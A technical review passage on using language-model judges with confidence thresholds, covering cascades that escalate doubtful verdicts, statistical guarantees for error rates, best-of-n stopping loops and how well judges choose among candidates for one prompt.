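When Jev's confidence was 0.9 or higher, it was as accurate as GPT-6, which costs almost 300 times as much. Nearly all of GPT-6's advantage was on items where Jev was less confident. A stricter threshold can't raise accuracy above the 98% in the last row, because the threshold can't exceed 1. Some of the remaining errors are probably mistakes in the benchmark labels. When a team member rechecked disputed HaluEval items without seeing the labels, the evidence didn't support the label on 24 of the 26 answers that both judges had supposedly got wrong.

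Jev was less accurate on JudgeBench, but it made few confident errors there. Its average confidence fell to 0.80, and it reached 0.9 on only 123 of the 350 pairs. Seven of those 123 verdicts were wrong, or 5.7%, compared with 1.8% on RewardBench. On reasoning tasks, then, Jev's weakness mostly means that a developer who uses a high threshold has to reject more verdicts.

The ranking was still weaker on these tasks. The AUROC of Jev's confidence was 0.88 on RewardBench, 0.83 on HaluEval and 0.73 on JudgeBench. When both models judged each JudgeBench pair once, GPT-6's stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.75 for Jev. In a later test on pairs of answers to instructions with explicit formatting rules, Jev's AUROC was only 0.57.

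### Elaborate wrong answers and unsupported prose

Jev's confidence is less reliable when the incorrect answer is more elaborate than the correct one. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, has correct and incorrect answers to each prompt in three writing styles, from plain to elaborate. On 500 of its prompts, the AUROC of Jev's confidence was 0.84 when both answers had the same style and 0.76 when the incorrect one was more elaborate. Jev's accuracy in single judgments also fell, from 85.4% to 76.6%, while GPT-6's fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%.

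When the incorrect answer was more elaborate, more of Jev's errors had a confidence high enough for a stopping rule to accept them. At a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, Jev was wrong on 17% of these pairs (26 of 151), compared with 5% of pairs in matching styles (7 of 136). A calibrated judge would be wrong on between 5% and 10% in that range. At 0.99 and above, Jev was wrong on only 5 of 354 pairs with a more elaborate incorrect answer, but a threshold that high excludes 76% of such pairs.

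If style raises Jev's confidence in single answers as it does in pairs, the wrong answers that a stopping loop accepts will tend to be well presented. The effect may be smaller when all the candidates come from one model and have similar styles.

Jev's confidence was uninformative when it judged prose without a source to check against. On 200 general chatbot responses, half of them labelled as containing hallucinations, Jev agreed with 53.5% of the labels, with an average confidence of 0.91 and an AUROC of 0.498. GPT-5.4 was similarly overconfident, agreeing with 56.0% of the labels at an average confidence of 0.96. On 400 summaries that came with their source documents, both models agreed with about 70% of the labels. Li and colleagues caution that the two samples also differ in content and in where their labels came from, so the source documents may not account for the whole difference.

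### Accepting or escalating a verdict

Li and colleagues used these results to build a cascade. Jev judges every item first. If its confidence reaches the threshold, its verdict is final. Otherwise, GPT-6 judges the item without seeing Jev's verdict.

Before the main experiment, they decided to use the lowest threshold at which the cascade stayed within two points of GPT-6's accuracy. On 96 labelled pairs, that threshold was 0.9. They then applied it unchanged to 1,610 other pairs.

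| Held-out pairs | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Fee relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 32% | 41% |

The escalated pairs contained 85% of Jev's errors. The cascade can beat GPT-6 because the two judges make different mistakes, but its 0.9-point margin is less secure than it looks. The margin comes entirely from RewardBench, where the blind recheck of 29 disagreements on a subset of the pairs agreed with GPT-6 in 17 cases and with Jev in 5. The saving also depends on which expensive judge the cascade is compared with. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more accurate than GPT-6 over the three public benchmarks and costs half as much, so a developer could get much of the saving by replacing GPT-6 with it.

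With GPT-5.6 as the second judge, the same rule chose a threshold of 0.7. The cascade then scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.6 alone on RewardBench and 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the threshold came from JudgeBench, so the easier pairs largely determined the threshold, which was too low for the harder ones.

A live test on two new sets of pairs avoided this by setting a separate threshold for each set, using 100 labelled pairs and a more cautious estimate of the accuracy loss. Jev was weak on both sets, with an overall accuracy of 76.1% compared with GPT-6's 90.2%. The rule set thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. On the remaining 570 pairs, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of them and cost 76% as much. The median waiting time was almost the same as GPT-6's, because both judges have to run on an escalated pair.

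Other cheap judges did worse as the first judge in the cascade. GPT-4.1 mini kept the cascade within a point of GPT-6, but so few of its verdicts were confident enough to accept that the cascade cost 62% as much as GPT-6 on RewardBench and 98% as much on JudgeBench. With Gemini 3 Flash, the cascade was cheap but lost 4.4 points on JudgeBench.

Li and colleagues also tested 21 open models with the same kind of interface as Jev, and six were within sampling error of Jev's accuracy on the three public benchmarks. The AUROC of their confidence was similar to Jev's, and for some models it was higher. Most of them answered in under a quarter of a second on a dedicated graphics processor. The cascade experiments did not include these models, so it is still unknown how well they would work in Jev's place.

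### The same threshold on different tasks

*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) reports results at different thresholds for three kinds of judgment. In answer verification, Jev judged whether a proposed answer to a multiple-choice question was correct, in 23 languages. In pairwise comparison, it judged which of two responses people had rated higher, and in rating, it gave a response one of five grades. The last two tasks covered 47 language varieties. Each table cell gives the accuracy of the judgments at or above the threshold, followed by the share of all judgments that reached it.

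| Task | No threshold | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer verification | 89.6% / 100% | 94.9% / 82% | 98.5% / 47% | 99.2% / 28% |
| Pairwise comparison | 74.6% / 100% | 78.7% / 82% | 84.0% / 53% | 86.7% / 38% |
| Rating | 35.9% / 100% | 46.9% / 30% | 62.9% / 4% | 69.3% / 2% |

At a threshold of 0.95, fewer than 1% of the accepted verdicts were wrong in answer verification, 13% in pairwise comparison and 31% in rating. A calibrated judge would be wrong on at most 5% in each task. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.95 removed most of the errors in answer verification and kept about a third of the accepted verdicts. In rating, it raised accuracy by 22 points, but almost no verdicts were still accepted. Pairwise comparison and rating are scored against human opinion, which may have no single right value, so part of the gap is probably disagreement among people. The gap is a problem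 for a developer who stops on a rating, whatever its cause.

Jev's errors in answer verification also vary by language, which the average doesn't show. Liu and colleagues counted the wrong answers that Jev rejected in English but accepted in translation. In languages with few resources for training models, such as Yoruba, these made up 8.25% of all candidate answers. Half of the candidates were wrong by design, so these were about one in six of the wrong answers. In high-resource languages, the figure was about one in 27.

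Liu and colleagues also tried escalating roughly the least confident 10% of judgments to GPT-6.1. Accuracy in answer verification rose from 89.6% to 92.7%, compared with 90.2% when they chose the judgments at random. Accuracy in pairwise comparison stayed at 74.6%. GPT-6.1 was less accurate than Jev on that task, so escalation could do little to improve accuracy, even if the confidence scores identified the doubtful cases well.

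Brom and Weigang studied how well a confidence threshold works under new conditions. Jev had to identify what a user wanted from a short request, choosing from five options, so the results are only indirect evidence about judging answers. They set the threshold on English requests so that 95% of accepted decisions would be correct, then applied it to 51 other language and country settings. Jev met the target in 8 of them. Ordinary typing errors were also enough to make a threshold set on clean text miss its target. Confidence still separated right decisions from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.96.

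### From single verdicts to a stopping loop

These experiments all accept or escalate single verdicts on existing answers. There seems to be no published test of Jev inside a best-of-n loop. The nearest experiment, in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, uses a different verifier. It was tested on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. With 32 candidates to choose from, the selection error rate was 24.7% with majority voting and 3.1% with the verifier. Both this comparison and the paper's test of early stopping left out prompts with no correct candidate. Accepting any candidate on those prompts is an error, so the results are probably better than a loop would achieve on a full workload.

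The clearest benefit of a judge like Jev is its low cost. At the fees in the first table, judging eight candidates costs about ten cents with GPT-6 and about a thirtieth of a cent with Jev. A GPT-6 judge can easily cost as much as the generator, which reduces the value of stopping early. Jev adds a negligible amount to the bill unless the candidates are very cheap, and each verdict adds only about 0.15 seconds of waiting.

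However, much of the favourable evidence doesn't apply to a loop. The cascade tests used pairs in which one answer was better, so they have the same limitation as other pairwise tests. In Li and colleagues' final-answer test, the judge had a reference solution, which it wouldn't have in a loop. HaluEval is closer because the judge assesses one answer at a time, but the judge is also given the evidence. That makes the test more like a system that answers questions from retrieved documents than one that solves mathematics problems. Answer verification in Liu and colleagues' study is the best match, since Jev had only the question, the options and one proposed answer.

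When Jev chose the more likely label on HaluEval, it accepted 94.4% of the faithful answers and 19.9% of the hallucinated ones, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 4.7. Half of the HaluEval answers are correct, which means 83% of the accepted ones are. If the generator were right only 5% of the time and the acceptance rates stayed the same, only 20% of the accepted answers would be correct. A higher threshold should improve both percentages, and label errors in HaluEval probably make Jev look worse than it is. Even so, precision measured on a balanced benchmark greatly overstates the precision to expect on hard prompts.

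When confidence is low, a cascade sends the same answer to a better judge, while a loop draws a new one from the generator. If Jev gives a candidate a 0.02 probability of being correct, a new draw makes sense. If it gives 0.5, the candidate may well be correct, and the problem may be too hard for Jev to check. The next candidate is then likely to get a similar probability, so the loop can use its whole budget without accepting any of several correct answers. This is most likely in mathematics, code and logic, where Jev's confidence is often low.

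A developer could combine the two by accepting candidates above a high threshold, redrawing those below a low one, and sending the rest to a stronger judge. Using the stronger judge is worthwhile when a call to it costs less than the draws it is likely to save. This will often be true for long reasoning traces, but for short answers it may be cheaper to draw again. The developer would have to set both thresholds using labelled candidates from the actual generator, because the same Jev confidence corresponded to very different error rates across the tasks and languages in these studies.

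## Setting a confidence threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Suppose a developer labels a few hundred of a judge's verdicts as right or wrong, then picks the lowest confidence threshold at which no more than 10% of the accepted verdicts are wrong. On new cases, the error rate will exceed 10% about half the time, because the threshold looked good partly by luck. A guarantee needs a safety margin, and standard statistical methods can determine how large it must be.

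### Testing a threshold on labelled examples

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, apply such a method to judge models. Let $\alpha$ be the highest error rate the developer will tolerate among accepted verdicts, and $\delta$ the highest tolerable chance of ending up with a worse one. At a threshold $\lambda$, the judge accepts $m$ of the labelled verdicts, and $k$ of those are wrong. The developer computes the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still have a probability of at least $\delta$:

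$$R^+(\lambda) = \sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(m, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}.$$

If the examples are independent, the true error rate exceeds this bound with probability at most $\delta$. The threshold passes if the bound is no higher than $\alpha$. For example, when $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 10% and the judge accepts 100 labelled verdicts at a threshold, that threshold passes if at most five of them are wrong. If the judge accepts only 22, none may be wrong, and if it accepts fewer than 22, the threshold cannot pass.

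A developer who tests many thresholds may find one that passes by luck. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) deals with this by dividing $\delta$ equally among the thresholds. With 40 thresholds, the smallest sample that can pass grows from 22 error-free verdicts to 57. *Trust or Escalate* avoids this increase with fixed-sequence testing. The procedure starts at a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, lowers it step by step until one fails, and keeps the last one that passed. It can keep a threshold whose true error rate is too high only if the strictest such threshold passes, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$.

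The threshold guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of labelled examples, at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of accepted verdicts will be right.

### Simulated annotators and a cascade of judges

The guarantee holds even if the judge's confidence is a poor indicator of whether its verdict is right, but very few verdicts may then be accepted. In *Trust or Escalate*, the judge compares two answers, and a verdict is right if it matches the human preference. To improve the confidence estimate, Jung and colleagues show the judge up to five choices by one human annotator and ask it to predict that annotator's choice in the new case. They repeat this for up to five annotators, average the probabilities the judge gives each answer, and use the larger average as the confidence.

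On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, these simulated annotators lowered GPT-4-turbo's ECE from 0.217 with plain token probabilities to 0.095, and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. Most of the calibration improvement seems to come from varying the examples rather than imitating real people, because examples with random labels already lowered the ECE to 0.113.

The full system is a cascade in which Mistral-7B judges first, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo. The system accepts the first verdict that reaches its judge's threshold, and abstains if none does. It sets each judge's threshold using the labelled examples that earlier judges left undecided, since those resemble the cases the judge will receive. Each judge's test uses a third of $\delta$, so the total chance of failure is at most $\delta$.

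Jung and colleagues calibrated the cascade on about 500 labelled examples with $\delta$ at 10% and repeated each experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. The table compares the cascade with two simpler ways of setting a threshold for GPT-4-turbo alone. Each cell gives the acceptance share and then the share of runs that met the target.

| Data and target agreement | Threshold equal to the target | Lowest threshold that fits the sample | Cascade with guarantee |
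|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries, 90% | 89.6% / 42.0% | 57.7% / 47.5% | 55.7% / 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | 95.2% / 0.1% | 60.9% / 54.4% | 63.2% / 91.0% |
| Auto-J, 80% | 72.0% / 2.4% | 42.9% / 56.5% | 42.6% / 90.2% |

The cascade accepted about as many verdicts as GPT-4-turbo did with a threshold fitted to the sample, but it met the target far more reliably. On the summaries, it still accepted fewer verdicts as the target rose, from 96% at a target of 70% to 78% at 80% and 29% at 95%.

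Whether the cascade saves money depends on the number of simulated annotators. On Chatbot Arena with a target of 85%, it cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once per pair when it used five annotators, and 0.66 times as much when it used one. Using one annotator instead of five lowered the acceptance share only from 63.2% to 60.9%. One would probably be enough for a stopping loop, which needs a verdict after every draw.

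### SCOPE and conformal calibration

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) sets the threshold by conformal calibration on labelled examples. The method assumes nothing about how the judge works, but it does assume that the new case and the labelled ones are exchangeable. This means that their order carries no information, so nothing about the cases themselves would show which one was new.

SCOPE's uncertainty score is designed to reduce position bias. The judge compares answers A and B in both orders, and SCOPE averages the two probabilities that A is better:

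$$\bar p = \frac{p_{\text{fwd}} + p_{\text{rev}}}{2}, \qquad s = -\bigl[\bar p \ln \bar p + (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\bigr].$$

The entropy $s$ is largest, at 0.69, when the average is 0.5. If A gets 0.95 in both orders, $s$ is 0.20. If A gets 0.95 when it comes first and 0.35 when it comes second, the average is 0.65 and $s$ is also about 0.65, so the judge will probably abstain. With only two options, limiting the entropy is equivalent to setting a threshold on the larger averaged probability, so the benefit comes from averaging over the two orders.

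SCOPE then takes the most lenient threshold at which

$$k + 1 \le \alpha m,$$

where $k$ of the $m$ accepted calibration verdicts are wrong. The added 1 allows for an error on the new case. With $\alpha$ at 10% and 100 accepted verdicts, SCOPE permits nine errors, while the exact bound in *Trust or Escalate* permits five.

SCOPE can be more lenient because its guarantee is weaker. Its theorem limits the error rate on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that allows too many errors. With the specialised judge Skywork-Critic on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the error rate averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points across random splits, so many splits must have exceeded the 10% target. The stricter guarantee would be more useful to a developer who calibrates once and then deploys the judge for months.

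The average error was between 9.7% and 9.9% for all four general-purpose judges on all three benchmarks. The share of verdicts accepted ranged from 25% for Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench to 98% for Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench. On JudgeBench, where the wrong answers are subtle, only 2% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts and 11% of Qwen2.5-14B's could be accepted.

Badshah and colleagues also report that SCOPE accepted up to 3.2 times as many verdicts as *Trust or Escalate* on MT-Bench. This is weak evidence about the threshold methods themselves, because their guarantees differ and the comparison used a much coarser confidence measure for *Trust or Escalate* than the original does. The tested version used the share of five votes, which has only three possible values, whereas the original averages probabilities.

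Calibrating on about 200 labelled pairs gave most of the acceptance share that calibrating on 1,000 did, but the labels have to be accurate. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, the acceptance share of Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench fell from 55% to 15%. Random flips make right verdicts look wrong, so the threshold becomes too strict. Labels that repeat the judge's own mistakes would make wrong verdicts look right, so the threshold would be too lenient and the guarantee would no longer hold.

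### When higher confidence doesn't mean lower risk

Fixed-sequence testing works best if the error rate falls steadily as the threshold rises, but Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that it doesn't always do so. With GPT-4 as the judge, higher-confidence verdicts did not always agree with people more often, even with simulated annotators. With Llama3-8B on Chatbot Arena, raising the threshold did not reliably raise agreement either.

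They also reran the cascade with newer judges and a target of 85% agreement. The cascade should have met this target in at least 90% of runs. It did on AlpacaEval (90.8%) and Chatbot Arena (90.2%), but not on TL;DR (73.6%) or HH-RLHF (46.9%), a set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

Unreliable ranking, which Jin and colleagues present as the weakness behind such failures, can't be the whole explanation. Fixed-sequence testing is valid for any sequence of thresholds the developer fixes in advance, whether or not the error rate changes steadily along it. If the error rate is too high at a strict threshold, the procedure should usually stop there and accept too few verdicts rather than too many. Sampling noise in the test data explains some of the misses. But with token probabilities as the confidence measure, the cascade missed the target on HH-RLHF in all 1,000 runs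 while accepting 59% of the cases. A valid test on exchangeable data would almost never do that, so the experiment probably departs from the theory in some other way too.

Their remedy is a small neural network that learns, from about 3,000 additional examples, to assign higher confidence to right verdicts than to wrong ones. It raised the success rate to 79.2% on TL;DR and 51.6% on HH-RLHF, still well short of 90%. The network takes as input the judge's probability for every subset of each annotator's examples. With five annotators and five examples each, that requires $5 \times 31 = 155$ judge calls per case, far too many for a loop meant to save computation.

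### Many attempts at the same task

Labelled examples are not independent if many of them come from the same task. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied judges that read the record of an AI agent's work and decide whether it completed its task. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In one dataset of simple web tasks, with 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks, outcomes within a task had a correlation of 0.80. The usual formula for the effective sample size gives

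$$\frac{512}{1 + (16-1)\times 0.80} \approx 39,$$

so the 512 attempts carry about as much information as 39 independent ones.

Gan and colleagues treated the attempts as independent and certified a threshold for deciding 98% of them automatically, with an error limit of 20% and $\delta$ at 5%. They then repeatedly drew 32 tasks at random from the dataset, with replacement, and recomputed the error rate, which exceeded 20% in 17.5% of these resamples. Deciding 98% of the attempts automatically was also a modest achievement, because the decisions were rejections and only 16% of the attempts had succeeded. A rule that rejected every attempt would have had an error rate of 16%, below the 20% limit.

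The alternative, TaskBoot, resamples whole tasks when it tests a threshold. It passes this check almost by construction, but other tests give better evidence for it. In simulations with a known error rate, it exceeded its limit in at most 1% of trials, even with only 20 tasks, and it stayed within the limit on new tasks from every real dataset. TaskBoot is still an approximation, which improves with the number of tasks. Using one attempt per task is exactly valid, but it certified nothing on any of the seven datasets. The evidence against the simpler certificate is also limited, because it clearly failed on only one real dataset, and three simulations designed to make it fail did not.

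Gan and colleagues could rarely certify a threshold for accepting attempts as successes, which a stopping loop needs. Most of the thresholds they certified were for rejecting attempts. Rescaling the confidence scores can't help, because the test uses only their order. With an error limit of 10%, GPT-5.6-sol could automatically reject 70% of attempts on live websites but none in a set of tool-use dialogues, where it ranked successes above failures less reliably.

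### Moving a threshold to another domain

A guarantee for one kind of task may fail on another. When Badshah and colleagues set thresholds on RewardBench for a 10% error rate and applied them to the harder MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the error rates were 15% to 20%. Thresholds set on the harder benchmarks and applied to RewardBench gave error rates of 3.5% to 6.7%, so the judge abstained more than necessary. The frozen threshold in Li and colleagues' cascade of Jev and GPT-5.6 was too low on JudgeBench for a similar reason.

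Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction fitted to a judge's confidence in one domain also works for that judge in another. Thirteen judges scored answers from two small generators in eight domains, including mathematics, code and summarisation, with 40 questions per domain. They tested 1,176 such transfers between domains. The corrections included temperature scaling, which makes all the confidences more or less extreme, and Platt scaling, which can also shift them up or down. The table covers the main group of 448 transfers, which used eight small judges.

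| Correction | Where the labels came from | Change in Brier score | Transfers with a worse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Another domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 labels from the target domain | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | Another domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling | 16 labels from the target domain | −0.136 | 12% |

The 34% and 9% figures whose contrast the paper highlights differ in both the method and the source of the labels. Temperature scaling carried over fairly well between domains, but Platt scaling needed labels from the target domain. The improvements were large partly because the original confidences were so bad, with an average Brier score of 0.414, compared with 0.25 for a constant confidence of 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on another domain worsened its score by 0.052 on average, and fitting on 16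 labels from the target domain improved it by the same amount.

The accuracy gap, the difference between the generator's accuracy in the two domains, predicted such failures poorly. Its correlation with the effect of Platt scaling was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and the correlation was 0.09 with the second generator. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which a judge assigns a confidence of 0.25 to half the answers and 0.75 to the other half. In one domain, these confidences match the share of answers that are correct. In another, answers with 0.25 are correct 75% of the time and answers with 0.75 are correct 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% in both domains, so the gap is zero even though the judge's confidence is misleading in the second.

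They also derived a test that can prove that a correction fails in a new domain. It raised no false alarms in simulations, but with 1,024 labels it detected only 13% of the failures. A developer with even a few labels from the new domain should use them to fit the correction or the threshold.

### Calibrating the whole stopped run

A best-of-n loop weakens these guarantees in two ways. Its candidates share a prompt, so 800 labelled candidates from 100 prompts provide much less information than 800 independent examples. Repeated attempts also lower precision, which fell from 87% on first draws to 65% in the uncapped loop of the earlier two-group example. Labelling more single candidates doesn't fix this. *How Many Posterior Samples?* (2026) describes a similar problem in adaptive sensing. When a rule checks after every sample, its threshold is not its overall error rate, so the paper calibrates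 the threshold together with the maximum number of samples.

The developer can restore the guarantee by treating each whole stopped run as one labelled example. For each calibration prompt, they run the loop exactly as in deployment, with the same generator, judge, threshold and cap, and label the answer it accepts. Each prompt then counts once, as a correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer. If the calibration prompts are independent draws from the same source as future prompts, the exact bound applies. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ at 10%, it allows up to five wrong answers among 100 accepted in calibration.

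To test several thresholds without new runs, the developer can draw all $n$ candidates for each prompt once, record the judge's confidence in each, and work out where the loop would have stopped at every threshold. At any threshold, the judge is more confident in the accepted candidate than in any earlier one, so only candidates that set a new confidence record need labels. Without ties, the $k$-th draw sets a record with probability $1/k$, so eight draws require an average of $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac18 \approx 2.7$ labels per prompt.

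*Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* (2026) reduces the number of labels needed in a related setting, where each example's calibration score is the rank of its first acceptable candidate. Labelling can stop once the missing labels could no longer change the threshold.

A different guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all prompts. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) monitors an agent after every step and stops runs that seem likely to fail. To avoid stopping too many good runs, it takes the highest warning score from each successful calibration run and sets the threshold from these maxima. The limit on false alarms then covers every check, however long the run. For best-of-n, a developer could take the highest confidence that any wrong candidate reaches in $n$ draws on each prompt. Setting a threshold that these maxima exceed on at most 10% of prompts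 would limit the loop to ten wrong answers per 100 prompts. That may not be strict enough if the loop answers few prompts. If it answered only 20 of the 100, ten wrong answers would be half of them.

A usable threshold may not exist. Mouzouni (2026) found in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* that a language model judge approved 38% to 94% of the incorrect answers it saw in a single call. If the judge is equally confident about right and wrong answers, every threshold may fail the test on hard prompts. The developer also has to recalibrate after changing the generator, the judge or the cap, because each affects which answers the loop accepts. Even a valid guarantee only covers the average error rate across prompts, so a loop can meet its target while most of its answers to the hardest prompts are wrong.

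## Choosing among candidates for the same prompt

A stopping loop that reaches its cap without accepting a candidate has to return the best one it has, as fixed best-of-n always does. A judge model's scores can separate easy prompts from hard ones, and even meet an error target, but still help little with that choice. Landesberg measured this difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidates, three from Llama-3.3-70B (one of them with a different system prompt) and one from a larger Llama model. A judge model scored each candidate from 0 to 100.

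### Agreement overall and within a prompt

Across all candidates, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which many developers would consider good enough. The within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Landesberg calculates it by subtracting each prompt's average score and average label from the scores and labels of its four candidates, which leaves only the differences among them.

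Most of the variation lies between prompts, which account for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the two kinds of agreement:

$$r = \sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}\; r_{\text{within}}.$$

The weights are 0.77 and 0.22, so agreement within prompts contributes only $0.22 \times 0.27 = 0.06$ to the total of 0.47. If the judge had been unable to rank candidates for the same prompt, its correlation would still have been 0.41.

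Two other measures describe the selection itself. Top-1 accuracy is how often the judge picks the candidate with the best label. It was 31.6%, while guessing among four gives about 25%. Recovery is the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $Q$ is the average label of the chosen candidates. The judge recovered 21.0%.

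If scores and labels are normally distributed and never tie, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation for any number of candidates. For other judges, recovery was fairly close to that correlation on a sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
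| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The choice of test candidates can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the main judge's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at choosing among the other four answers.

### How ties turn selection into chance

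The judge used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of comparisons between candidates for the same prompt were ties. Landesberg gives an example with four candidates whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The table shows what happens with different scores if the system breaks ties at random.

| Judge's scores, in the same order | Average quality of the choice | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
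| 85, 85, 85, 85 | 0.74 | 0% |
| 85, 85, 85, 80 | 0.76 | 13% |
| 85, 85, 80, 80 | 0.80 | 37% |
| 90, 85, 85, 85 | 0.90 | 100% |
| 85, 90, 85, 85 | 0.70 | −27% |

In the first row, the choice among the four answers is random, even if the judge is right that all four are good. The judge's overall correlation would still improve if it gave 40 to every answer on some harder prompt.

A finer scale alone would probably not help much. In a simulation, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. The more likely problem is that the judge gives most decent answers one of the same few scores.

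On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per candidate reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. (The paper doesn't explain why accuracy on these prompts was so far above 31.6% even before averaging.) Another version scored every candidate once, then rescored only the top two if their scores were close. It reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 judge calls per prompt instead of 20.

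### What the reference labels measure

Landesberg takes the labels from an earlier data release without saying who or what produced them. They appear to come from Landesberg and Narayan (2025). *Causal Judge Evaluation* used the same generators and the same source of prompts, and its reference labels were quality scores from GPT-5, not human votes. If these are the same labels, recovery measures how well one model's choices match another model's scores.

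Landesberg and Narayan scored each answer once, at a temperature of 1, so the labels also contain random noise. This noise matters most when the answers are similar. It lowers the within-prompt correlation and makes the highest of the four labels higher than the best answer's true quality. Even a judge that scored every answer at its true quality would therefore recover less than 100%.

It is also unclear which model was the main judge. Landesberg names GPT-5, but in a separate test on 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% by scoring candidates one at a time. The cheap judge in Landesberg and Narayan was GPT-4.1-nano. When Landesberg tested that model against GPT-5.2's labels, its correlations were 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, almost the same as the main judge's. The 21% may therefore come from a much weaker judge than GPT-5.

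But the gap between overall and within-prompt agreement doesn't depend on these labels. On 512 MATH problems, where each answer is either right or wrong, the correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems, and recovery was 30%. A test on 24 prompts used four fresh answers from a single generator, the usual setting for best-of-n. The correlation was 0.70 overall and 0.29 within prompts, and recovery was only 2.2%. That exact recovery figure is unreliable because the test was small and used GPT-5.2 as the reference.

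### Comparing candidates directly

If a judge model gives two answers the same score because it tends to reuse the same scores, asking it which answer is better may reveal a preference. Landesberg compared scoring answers individually with choosing the better one, using 7,000 pairs of answers.

| Format | Ties | Correct when not tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
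| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 pairs, the single scores were tied although the labels differed. The direct comparison favored one answer in nearly all of these and was right 78.5% of the time. Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately bad answer.

Single scores did better than comparisons in a stricter test with four candidates per prompt, in which the judge compared all six pairs. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% with single scores and 12.3% with comparisons on 100 prompts. GPT-5 recovered 79.8% and 68.6% on 40 prompts. Comparing pairs also used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, but the reversal is consistent with the doubt about the main judge. If the single scores in the larger test came from GPT-4.1-nano and the comparisons from GPT-5, much of the improvement from 21.1% to 61.2% would be due to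 the better model.

A loop could compare each new candidate only with the best one so far, which takes three comparisons for four candidates. Neither test covers this method. A developer who wants to use comparisons should test them on groups as large as the system will produce, because results for two candidates may not hold for four.

### Research agents and small code judges

Selection is harder still when the candidates are long. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents, which search for information over many steps and then write a report. They took a reference run, had a language model insert one specific error into a copy, and checked whether the judge scored the original higher. The best judges did so for 45.7% of errors in reasoning, 54.5% of errors in using tools and 47.5% of errors in the final report. Ties counted as failures,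 so the rates below 50% don't mean the judges did worse than guessing.

Accuracy fell further when the judge had to score the original above all of four to seven flawed copies. Some drop is inevitable because there are more copies to beat. The drop was larger for the record of the agent's steps than for the final reports, which are shorter and easier to compare. Showing the judge only the altered step or passage improved accuracy considerably, for example from 37.1% to 55.7% for GPT-5.4 on reasoning errors. In practice nobody knows where the error is, so the judge would have to check every step of every candidate.

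Each copy in *Time to REFLECT* differs from the original in one place, while separate runs of an agent differ throughout. Separate runs may be easier to tell apart, but each may also have several faults that the judge has to weigh against one another.

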